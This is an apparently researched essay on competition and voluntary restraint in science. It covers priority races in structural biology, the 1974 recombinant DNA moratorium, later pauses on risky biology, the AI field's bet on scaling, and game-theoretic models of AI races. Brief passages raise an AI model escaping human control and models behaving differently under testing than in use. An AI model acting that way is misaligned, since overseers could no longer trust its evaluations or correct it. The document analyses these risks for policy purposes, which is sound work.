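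Fixing rushed work takes a long time because the second team usually has to start again. In one of Hill and Stein's examples, a scientist could spend a year on a good structure but rushes out a worse one in six months. Another scientist needs a year to produce the good one, so together they spend 18 months on a 12-month job. An ornithologist who publishes half of a survey of bird proteins wastes much less, since someone else can add the other half. The genome draft was more like the bird survey, because the public laboratories could keep most of it and fill in the gaps.

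Hill and Stein estimate that repeated work since 1971 cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion at $120,000 per structure, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if the price per structure also varies. The middle of that range is at least as much as the whole Human Genome Project cost. The upper figures are doubtful because they include more than 33,000 repeats that didn't improve on the first version and may have had another purpose. Even the lower figures assume that nobody would have repeated the work without a race, although better X-ray equipment could have prompted some repeats anyway. They also don't subtract the benefit of having a rough structure sooner.

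Crystallographers once had a custom that avoided much of this duplicated work. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that team to solve the protein's structure. Having several teams is useful while nobody knows who will succeed in growing crystals, but once one team has them, a second adds little. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. The genome project had a similar arrangement, a public register where laboratories announced which regions they planned to sequence. Unlike the crystallographers' custom, the register was backed by funders.

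### How much the loser loses

Under the priority rule, scientists fear that finishing second will leave them with almost nothing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the actual loss in 1,611 races where both teams had uploaded a structure before either became public, so the losers had done the work before they learned they had lost. The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning ones, or 44 percent of the two papers' combined total.

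Most of the loss came from publishing in a less prestigious journal. Reputation also affected citations. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of their combined citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent, less than the loser.

The economists also asked structural biologists what they would expect in a race where the project was good enough for a top journal and the loser was beaten early. The last column of the table covers the races most like that one.

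| | Scientists expect | All projects or races | Most comparable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, after the work is complete | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that the losing paper still appears | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by finishing second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

An exaggerated fear of losing can cause haste by itself. Suppose a scientist is sure to be first if she publishes now, and her paper is worth 100 points. Three more months of checks would raise its value to 108 but add a 20 percent chance of coming second. If coming second lowers the paper's value by 21 percent, waiting is worth about 103 on average, so she should wait. If she believes it lowers the value by 59 percent, waiting looks worth only about 95, so she publishes. Some journals, including *PLOS Biology*, now accept papers from teams that a rival has recently beaten to publication, which reduces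 the actual penalty as well as the fear.

These scientists may have been less mistaken than the table suggests. After losing one race, scientists received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and beginners received 34 percent fewer. The study looks mainly at teams that had already finished, and those who gave up when a rival published halfway through their project presumably lost more.

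### Mistakes that later work can't repair

Poor protein structures mostly add research risk, since a drug company may waste money relying on one, but they rarely endanger anyone. Hill and Stein's results therefore show that competition makes people work faster and less carefully, but not how much hazard this creates. Some faults in AI resemble gaps in the genome draft, because a company can release a model and correct it later. Scientists took an average of three years to improve a bad protein structure, but if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic or escaped human control, no second team could undo the harm by redoing the work more carefully.

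Openness is also harder to use as a remedy in AI. Publishing the genome reduced what Celera could win without giving anyone a dangerous machine. Publishing the workings of the most capable AI models would reduce the advantage of being first, but would also give those capabilities to people who might misuse them. If labs exaggerate how much they would lose by coming second, correcting that fear would be safer. Nobody has measured that loss for AI companies the way Hill and Stein did for biologists, and with investors and customers at stake, the fear may be closer to the truth.

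## The recombinant DNA moratorium: scientists who stopped their own work

The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study hurried because a rival might publish first. Molecular biologists had the same worry in July 1974, but they agreed to stop some of their most promising experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They seem to have kept the agreement until they met seven months later to decide what to do next.

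### The first gene-splicing experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to put the virus's genes into the bacterium *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes might spread among people. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but after consulting colleagues he gave up that part of the work.

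Gene splicing then became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco cuts DNA so that the ends stick together, which let researchers join DNA from almost any two sources. In 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, used the enzyme to combine two plasmids (small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that carried resistance to different antibiotics. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) argues that the frog experiment was the turning point. It suggested that dangerous genes could cross between species and that bacteria could make drugs such as insulin.

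Berg's group had lost the credit for cloning genes because he held back, and the danger remained. Other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up.

### The letter and the Asilomar meeting

In June 1973, scientists who had heard Boyer describe the antibiotic work voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy chose Berg to lead a committee, which met in April 1974. In his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Fredrickson, a former NIH director, repeats Berg's recollection that one member said they would tell people to stop if they had "any guts at all".

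Eleven scientists, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, signed the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid. For other animal DNA, they asked only for care. They also asked the NIH for an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

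In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Watson now wanted to end the halt without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer methods. On the third evening, lawyers explained how victims of an accident might sue, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up making the rules. This seems to have made the scientists keener to agree among themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen.

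*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching precautions to the estimated risk, starting with strict ones and relaxing them as knowledge improved.

| Level of containment | Typical experiment | Main precautions, each level adding to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
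| Low | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes, or from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure kept low, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Some work with disease-causing organisms | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

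They still wanted scientists to defer work with toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, and batches of more than 10 litres that could make something harmful.

The most useful new idea was biological containment, which means using bacteria, plasmids and viruses that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, promoted it so effectively that some participants stayed up that night and designed a safer virus for carrying genes.

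The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976, NIH replaced them with guidelines that it described as stricter than Asilomar's (NIH, 1976). *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) sets out four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, with a minimum of each for every permitted experiment. At the middle biological level, no more than one in 100 million bacteria could keep the spliced gene alive outside special laboratory conditions. If a spill released 1,000 such bacteria, the chance that the gene survived would be at most about one in 100,000. But 10 litres of dense culture contain roughly ten trillion bacteria, and if all of them escaped, up to 100,000 could keep the gene alive. Even weakened bacteria therefore needed careful handling,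 especially in large batches.

### Why the halt held

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the halt the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists universally observed it. Berg and Singer had helped to organise the moratorium, and nobody inspected laboratories, but there is no well-known case of a breach.

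One reason is that few laboratories could do the work and their leaders knew each other, but that was not enough by itself. Lewis had earlier refused to share some unusual hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to precautions, and Watson had threatened to force him to hand them over. The NIH then began sharing such viruses only with outside researchers who signed an agreement, and Fredrickson notes that several broke it.

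When Berg stopped alone, others overtook him. The 1974 letter probably worked better because it applied to every rival at once, so each laboratory lost the same few months and none fell behind the others. Breaking the halt would also have brought little benefit, since scientists get credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation.

Scientists also gave up little by stopping. The letter covered only two types of experiment, so most researchers had other work to do, and they could expect a decision within months. Afterwards, anyone who developed a weaker strain of bacteria could use it to do experiments that the rules would otherwise confine to scarce high-security laboratories. Precautions therefore helped scientists get ahead instead of holding them back, as they would in a race to the bottom.

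NIH funding mattered more for the later rules than for the halt itself. The NIH paid for much of American molecular biology and some European work, but in July 1974 it had no rule to enforce. It had only been asked to write one, though that request may have made grant applicants cautious. The 1976 guidelines bound everyone who used NIH money for the research. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies adopted these rules and most companies chose to comply.

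Companies had little at stake in 1974, but that was changing. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing that November, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the containment rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. The breach happened when being first had become much more valuable, though one case doesn't prove that money was the cause.

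### What Asilomar left out

Berg chose most of the participants. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking for the halt to continue until the public had more say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. No member of the group attended, and one later said that a single left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

The organisers also excluded deliberate misuse. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, described gene splicing as possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use. Baltimore explained that the organisers left this out because participants disagreed about whether it would infringe on free inquiry (quoted in Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick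 in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA.

Berg and Singer reply that the organisers deliberately left out ethical and legal questions because there was little time, many of the applications were speculative, and accidents were more urgent. The organisers could also point out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the Asilomar conference, and the Soviet weapons programme continued anyway. A statement from the conference would hardly have stopped it. A voluntary halt mainly restrains those who want to cooperate, so it does much more to prevent accidents than weapons development.

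The reply is weaker on public participation, because the people at risk from an accident had no say in how much risk was acceptable. They demanded a say soon afterwards. Several states and towns regulated the research, and Congress considered bills that ranged from licensing to a complete moratorium, though none became law. In late 1978 the NIH added 14 members to its committee, six of whom were not biologists. Berg and Singer think the public debate, which many scientists resented, helped prevent a restrictive national law.

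### Was the danger exaggerated?

By 1995 Berg and Singer accepted that the scientists who had seen no risk were right. Researchers had done millions of experiments without a documented harm to public health, which is far better evidence of safety than the shuttle's 24 successful flights. If a million similar experiments cause no accident, the chance of an accident in each is probably below three in a million. However, researchers did the early experiments under strict containment and did not attempt the most dangerous kinds, so the record is weaker evidence about the risk of those.

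Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by what scientists learned later. The experiments that could show whether the work was dangerous were among those the participants had deferred. A pause of seven months seems a small delay to accept for not running them carelessly. The rules that followed were a greater burden, because the NIH did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978. In July 1981 it exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used. Baltimore had by then proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the committee kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

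In a 1977 television interview quoted by the magazine Distillations, Berg said that speaking out had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

### Two later attempts at restraint

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or more deadly in mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten. It ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such proposals individually before funding them.

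A funder can enforce a halt like this without the scientists' agreement, but only on research it funds. Virologists also had a harder time finding a safe substitute than the gene splicers did. Gene splicers could use weakened bacteria because the bacteria were only a tool, but virologists studying what makes a virus spread may not be able to learn that from a virus that can't.

The second case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. DNA, proteins and many other molecules could each take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things overwhelmingly use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Antibodies might not work against it, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not recognise it, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife. In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS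 Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against creating one.

So far nobody appears to have defied them. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be building a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts think building one would take another 10 to 30 years. Restraint is easy for now because nobody is giving up a discovery within reach.

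Scientists disagree about where to stop. Mirror versions of single proteins could make longer-lasting drugs, and other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. At the end of 2025, an international group of experts warned that combined progress in these two fields could make a mirror cell possible. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that cheaper methods could also let more people attempt one. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want governments to ban or heavily restrict the research. Unlike the 1974 halt, this one has no planned end.

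### A checklist for voluntary restraint

Three cases are too few to show which conditions are essential, but they suggest questions to ask about any later attempt, including the AI companies' 2026 statements on slowing down.

| Question | Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Virus research, 2014–17 | Mirror bacteria, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the people who could do the work know each other? | Mostly | Mostly | Yes for now, but their number may grow |
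| Do all rivals stop together? | Yes | Only those with US government funding | Apparently, though none is close to success |
| Would others notice a breach? | Probably, on publication | Yes, in funded projects | Uncertain |
| Can someone enforce the limit? | Not at first; later the NIH could | Yes, through funding | No single body can |
| Is stopping cheap? | Yes, a few months' delay | No, for the affected projects | Yes, while success is distant |
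| Is it clear what must stop? | Yes, two types of experiment | Partly; about half the projects got exemptions | Yes for whole organisms, but not for the steps towards them |
| Is there a date or test for ending the halt? | Yes, a meeting within months | Yes, a new review policy | No |
| Is there a safer way to continue? | Yes, weakened bacteria and graded containment | Sometimes | Yes for single molecules, but not for whole organisms |

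## The AI field's shared bet on scaling

AI researchers never made a written agreement about what to pursue, as the gene splicers did about what to stop. Yet since about 2012, most of the field's money has gone into one approach, training neural networks. These are programs made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called parameters, until the network does its task well. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of units, and scaling means giving them more parameters, data and computing power.

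### How benchmarks became a common goal

Until the 1980s, AI researchers in the United States had generous grants, little oversight and no agreed way to tell whether they were making progress. Most of them built programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how companies sold such programs for ambitious tasks like medical diagnosis, the programs failed, and funding then dried up.

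DARPA, the US military's research agency, still wanted a computer that could transcribe speech, but had only a small budget for it. Allen Sears, one of its managers, proposed a competition. Each team would run its program on recordings the team had not heard before. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The statistical method, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively the next year.

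Researchers now call such a test a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its four parts: a task, a standard dataset split between training and testing, a score, and a public ranking. The ranking lets everyone see which work serves the goal. Researchers could agree that fewer wrong words was better even if they disagreed about what intelligence is.

At first this left room for variety. In the 1990s and 2000s several families of methods scored about equally well and took turns being popular. Neural networks were out of favour when, in 2012, one called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest to label photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's, but it had 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson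 says that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. A benchmark can therefore lead a field to accept a method it had wrongly dismissed, much as a dissenting scientist does in Kitcher's model.

After 2013, benchmarks had the opposite effect. Koch and Peterson estimate that publications on neural networks took off while work on other methods stayed flat, so the other methods' share of a fast-growing field shrank. They think that benchmarks encourage this. If a researcher needs a record score to publish, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current record holder. The improvement may not be real. According to *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge research by its ideas, random differences between training runs can be larger than the gains papers report.

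### Why the chips favoured neural networks

AlexNet could be so large because its creators trained it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do thousands of the individual multiplications at once. A method whose steps must run in order gains much less from a GPU.

In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that deep learning had won a "hardware lottery". *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) summarises her argument. Many of the main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them at scale until the right chips, software and data existed, and the chips came from an unrelated industry. Deep learning's success then attracted investment, which paid for more data and more computers suited to neural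 networks and left other methods further behind.

Hooker's argument weakens the claim that deep learning won purely on merit, but it doesn't show that another method would have done better with chips designed for it. Someone would have to build those chips to find out, and few companies have a reason to pay for that.

### A predictable return

Koch and Peterson quote an anonymous scientist at Apple who says that intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable, while adding data and computing power to a model may bring smaller and smaller improvements, "but at least you are guaranteed".

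In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported a scaling law for language models. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve as the computing power used in training grows. If developers choose the model's size well, loss is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is that computing power. Ten times as much computing power then lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and 100 times as much by about 21 percent. A company can train several small models, draw the curve, and estimate the loss of a model costing $100 million before it spends the money.

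This greatly reduces research risk, and it helps explain why investors who would not fund a speculative theory of intelligence will fund a data centre. But the curve predicts only the loss, not which abilities a lower loss will bring or whether any of them will be dangerous. A lab can therefore be fairly sure that its next model will be better without knowing what new hazards it will pose.

Companies and investors have put money behind the bet on scaling. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, or about 36-fold every three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Quartz, citing the same index, reports that private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion. That is roughly seven times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation, although it includes investment in many companies that only build products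 on other companies' models. Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion, but this excludes government funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000.

### How companies came to lead

Scaling also changed who could do leading research. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had become more prominent at the main AI conferences since 2012. In a 2023 *Science* article, summarised in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson argued that companies increasingly controlled the field's computing power, data and skilled researchers. Almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Industry's share of the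 largest models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

Companies produce most notable AI models but only a small share of AI papers. In 2025, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 models that the research group Epoch AI considered notable (91.6 percent), and universities alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42. Yet industry produced only 11.5 percent of AI papers in 2024, compared with 68.1 percent for academia. Epoch AI selects notable models by hand for reasons such as record results, historical importance or many citations, so its list favours work that does well on benchmarks. Even so, most people who publish on AI evidently have little influence over what the most capable models are like.

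Outside researchers also see less of how leading models work. In 2020 developers released the training code for about half of notable models, but by 2025 they withheld it for 80 of the 95. Polanyi's helpers coordinated by watching each other fit pieces into the puzzle, whereas outside researchers can now see a leading model's scores but often not how its developer achieved them.

### Has AI research become narrower?

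Klinger and colleagues tried to measure this using AI papers that researchers had posted in a large public archive up to August 2020. A program sorted the vocabulary of the abstracts into 750 topics, of which they kept 557 after removing those that were too general or too hard to interpret. They then measured diversity in three ways:

- **Balance** is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics.
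- **The Rao-Stirling index** also takes into account how different the topics are. It is roughly the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.
- **The Weitzman measure** adds up the distances between topics but ignores how many papers each one has, so a few eccentric papers can keep it high.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012, then levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure grew earlier and was less consistent afterwards. The results were broadly similar when the researchers changed how they chose the papers and sorted the topics.

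So AI research became more varied during the first five years of the deep learning boom, whereas Koch and Peterson's word "monoculture" suggests that it narrowed. The findings probably differ because Koch and Peterson counted methods, while Klinger and colleagues counted topics, which include applications such as medical scans and self-driving cars. A field that uses one method on more and more problems would look narrower in the first study and broader in the second. Methods matter more for research risk, because a hidden weakness in deep learning would affect both the medical scans and the cars.

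Klinger and colleagues also found that research involving companies was less diverse than other research by all three measures. It concentrated on deep learning and computing infrastructure, with less work on health, ethics and other AI methods. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The researchers compared 188 of them in 18 ways, allowing for how much each one published, and companies' research was narrower by a statistically significant margin in only five. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had some of the narrowest research, alongside Google and Microsoft, so being central to the field may narrow an organisation's research as much as a profit motive does.

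Those data end before chatbots became popular. A newer study, *From inference to prediction* (2026), examines how AI methods have spread through other sciences. Since 2015, deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad domains it covers. Linear and logistic regression, older statistical methods that researchers often use to explain results as well as predict them, have stagnated or fallen behind. The study counts the techniques that papers mention, so it shows where deep learning is spreading but not whether it is the best tool for each job.

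### What scaling has achieved since

Many researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in which 76 percent of 475 respondents thought this was unlikely or very unlikely to work. François Chollet, a prominent AI researcher, told Koch and Peterson that the field had been seeing diminishing returns for years, and that a training run costing billions might make a model 20 percent better.

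In 2026 AI models settled several famous open problems in mathematics, found flaws in cryptography that protects the internet, and wrote most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. These advances are hard to describe as a 20 percent improvement. Anyone who abandoned large neural networks in 2024, thinking the networks had stopped improving, made a mistake.

Despite this, the respondents to the AAAI survey may still be right, because they were asked about AGI and about current methods. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it work through intermediate steps before it answers. Better data can also substitute for size. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because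 its training data was carefully selected. Some of the recent progress therefore came from the new ideas that a scaling monoculture was supposed to discourage. But these ideas improve large neural networks and don't replace them, so the field's methods have become more sophisticated but not much more varied.

### A sensible concentration or a shared point of failure?

The case for concentration is that the field did roughly what a good planner would have done. In Kitcher's model, the planner puts more people on the method with better prospects, and the evidence for deep learning kept getting stronger. A common method also lets everyone benefit from the same chips, software and training tricks. Yann LeCun, who designed the 1989 network, criticized colleagues who complained that deep learning lacked a theory, comparing them to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light despite having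 dropped them elsewhere.

But a planner would keep a few people working on the alternatives, and companies have little reason to pay for that. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and maintaining a second one. Society would benefit from having the second one available if circumstances changed, but whoever maintains it gets only a small part of that benefit, so too few people work on it.

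Labs that share a method are more likely to all fail together. Suppose five labs each have an 80 percent chance of reaching some goal. If their methods have nothing in common, the chance that all five fail is about 0.03 percent. If all five depend on one method that has an 80 percent chance of working, the chance that they all fail is 20 percent. Real labs are somewhere in between, because they share the basic approach but train their models differently. They also share suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so an earthquake or a war in Taiwan could delay all the labs at once.

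Variety doesn't reduce danger as reliably. Suppose any method has a 10 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw that testing misses. If five labs share one method, there is a 10 percent chance that all their systems are dangerous, and otherwise none are. If they use five unrelated methods, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one system is dangerous, but almost no chance that all are. Five methods are therefore worse than one if a single uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but better if the danger is that hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on systems that fail in the same way. A shared method also makes safety research easier, because a technique that works on one company's models is more likely to work on another's.

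The case for funding alternatives, as for parallel paths in general, therefore depends on their purpose. Research into methods that people can understand and test more easily than today's neural networks might reduce both research risk and hazard, but it could also fail.

### How much goes to safety?

Nobody publishes a complete account of what the world spends on capability research and safety research, and the available counts measure different things. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University used software to classify papers and estimated that about 2 percent of AI research published between 2017 and 2022 was about safety. In 2025, Stephen McAleese, a researcher who tracks the field, estimated how many people worked on AI safety at each organisation on a list. His total was about 1,100 people worldwide, with about 600 doing technical work and the rest working on subjects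 such as policy.

If each of those 1,100 people cost $500,000 a year, including computing, the total would be $550 million, or about 0.2 percent of American private investment in AI. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance in research, because most of the investment pays for data centres and products. The staff count also misses people who do safety work as part of another job, and it predates Anthropic's recent transfer of staff to safety work. Still, these errors would have to be enormous to account for the whole gap.

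Computing power would be a better measure for some kinds of safety research, but labs rarely disclose how they divide it, though OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to one safety effort in 2023. Some work also serves both safety and commercial goals. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in many situations and easier to sell.

Benchmarks may partly explain the imbalance. A company that raises its coding score can show investors and customers a number that everyone understands. Stanford HAI finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, and that the standard data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist. A lab that makes its model less likely to deceive people has no equally well-known ranking in which to show the improvement. Better safety benchmarks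 would help, but labs would then have a reason to train models to score well on them, which is risky when a model can behave differently in tests than in use.

### Should AGI be the common goal?

Researchers use benchmarks to choose their next step, but several leading companies say their ultimate aim is AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should give up that aim.

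People who say they share the goal of building AGI may want quite different things. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but its contract with Microsoft reportedly set the bar at systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists other definitions, including Google DeepMind's scale, on which leading chatbots already count as "emerging" AGI, and Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The same system could therefore count as AGI under one definition but not another.

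Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that a vague goal makes for bad science and bad engineering. Researchers can't refute a claim of progress towards AGI if nobody has said what would count against it. Calling a system "general" also lets developers put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but nobody can list those conditions for a system that is supposed to do everything. This affects hazard as well as research risk, because testers are likely to miss a danger that appears only in unforeseen uses.

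They propose that the field instead pursue many specific goals, spread computing power more evenly among them, and involve more people in choosing them. They accept that a single goal can be crucial when a problem demands collective action, as climate change does, but don't think AI research should start by assuming it needs one.

One reply is that AGI should be better defined rather than replaced. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define it in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into separate abilities, and test models on each. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory. For people who accept the definition, this largely answers the complaint that nobody can say what AGI is.

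Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better definitions might avoid some of the problems. They answer that a single unifying goal would still crowd out others, and that the term has attracted too much hype for a careful definition to rescue it. Politicians now hear it too. In January 2025 the head of the investment company SoftBank, Masayoshi Son, told President Trump at the White House to expect AGI within his term, according to Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*

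Both sides may overestimate how much the word matters. If every lab stopped using it tomorrow, investors would still pay for more capable models, and they could still use the scaling curve to estimate roughly what they were buying. Defining the word more precisely would not necessarily help either. A target of $100 billion in profits is already precise, and a percentage score would give the labs one more ranking to compete over.

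A larger problem is that none of these definitions of AGI requires safety, so a lab could meet all of them with a system it can't control. By contrast, Kennedy's goal for Apollo required NASA to return a man safely to Earth as well as land him on the Moon.

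## Models and experiments on AI races

Labs that choose the same method still have to decide how much care to take, and a lab that takes less care may finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and researchers still build on it.

### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

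A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The payoffs in the earlier two-lab example, where a catastrophe was far worse than losing, correspond to e = 0.2. The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 1, a team gains as much ground by dropping all its precautions as it would by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

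Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all the teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table shows this result for μ = 1 and the results when teams know more.

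| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case. A shared goal would reduce enmity, because a team that wants the same outcome as its rivals minds losing less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

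More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At μ = 3 and e = 0.2, the chance of disaster is 5.3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that knows it is weak would rarely win by being careful, so it loses little by dropping its precautions. When every team's capability is public and the best team leads the second by Δ, the best team chooses a safety level of Δ/e. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to take a risk and overtake it. At e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.1 therefore has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster.

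### More labs, same resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more rivals increase the danger, but for a different reason. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so the industry spends less on safety.

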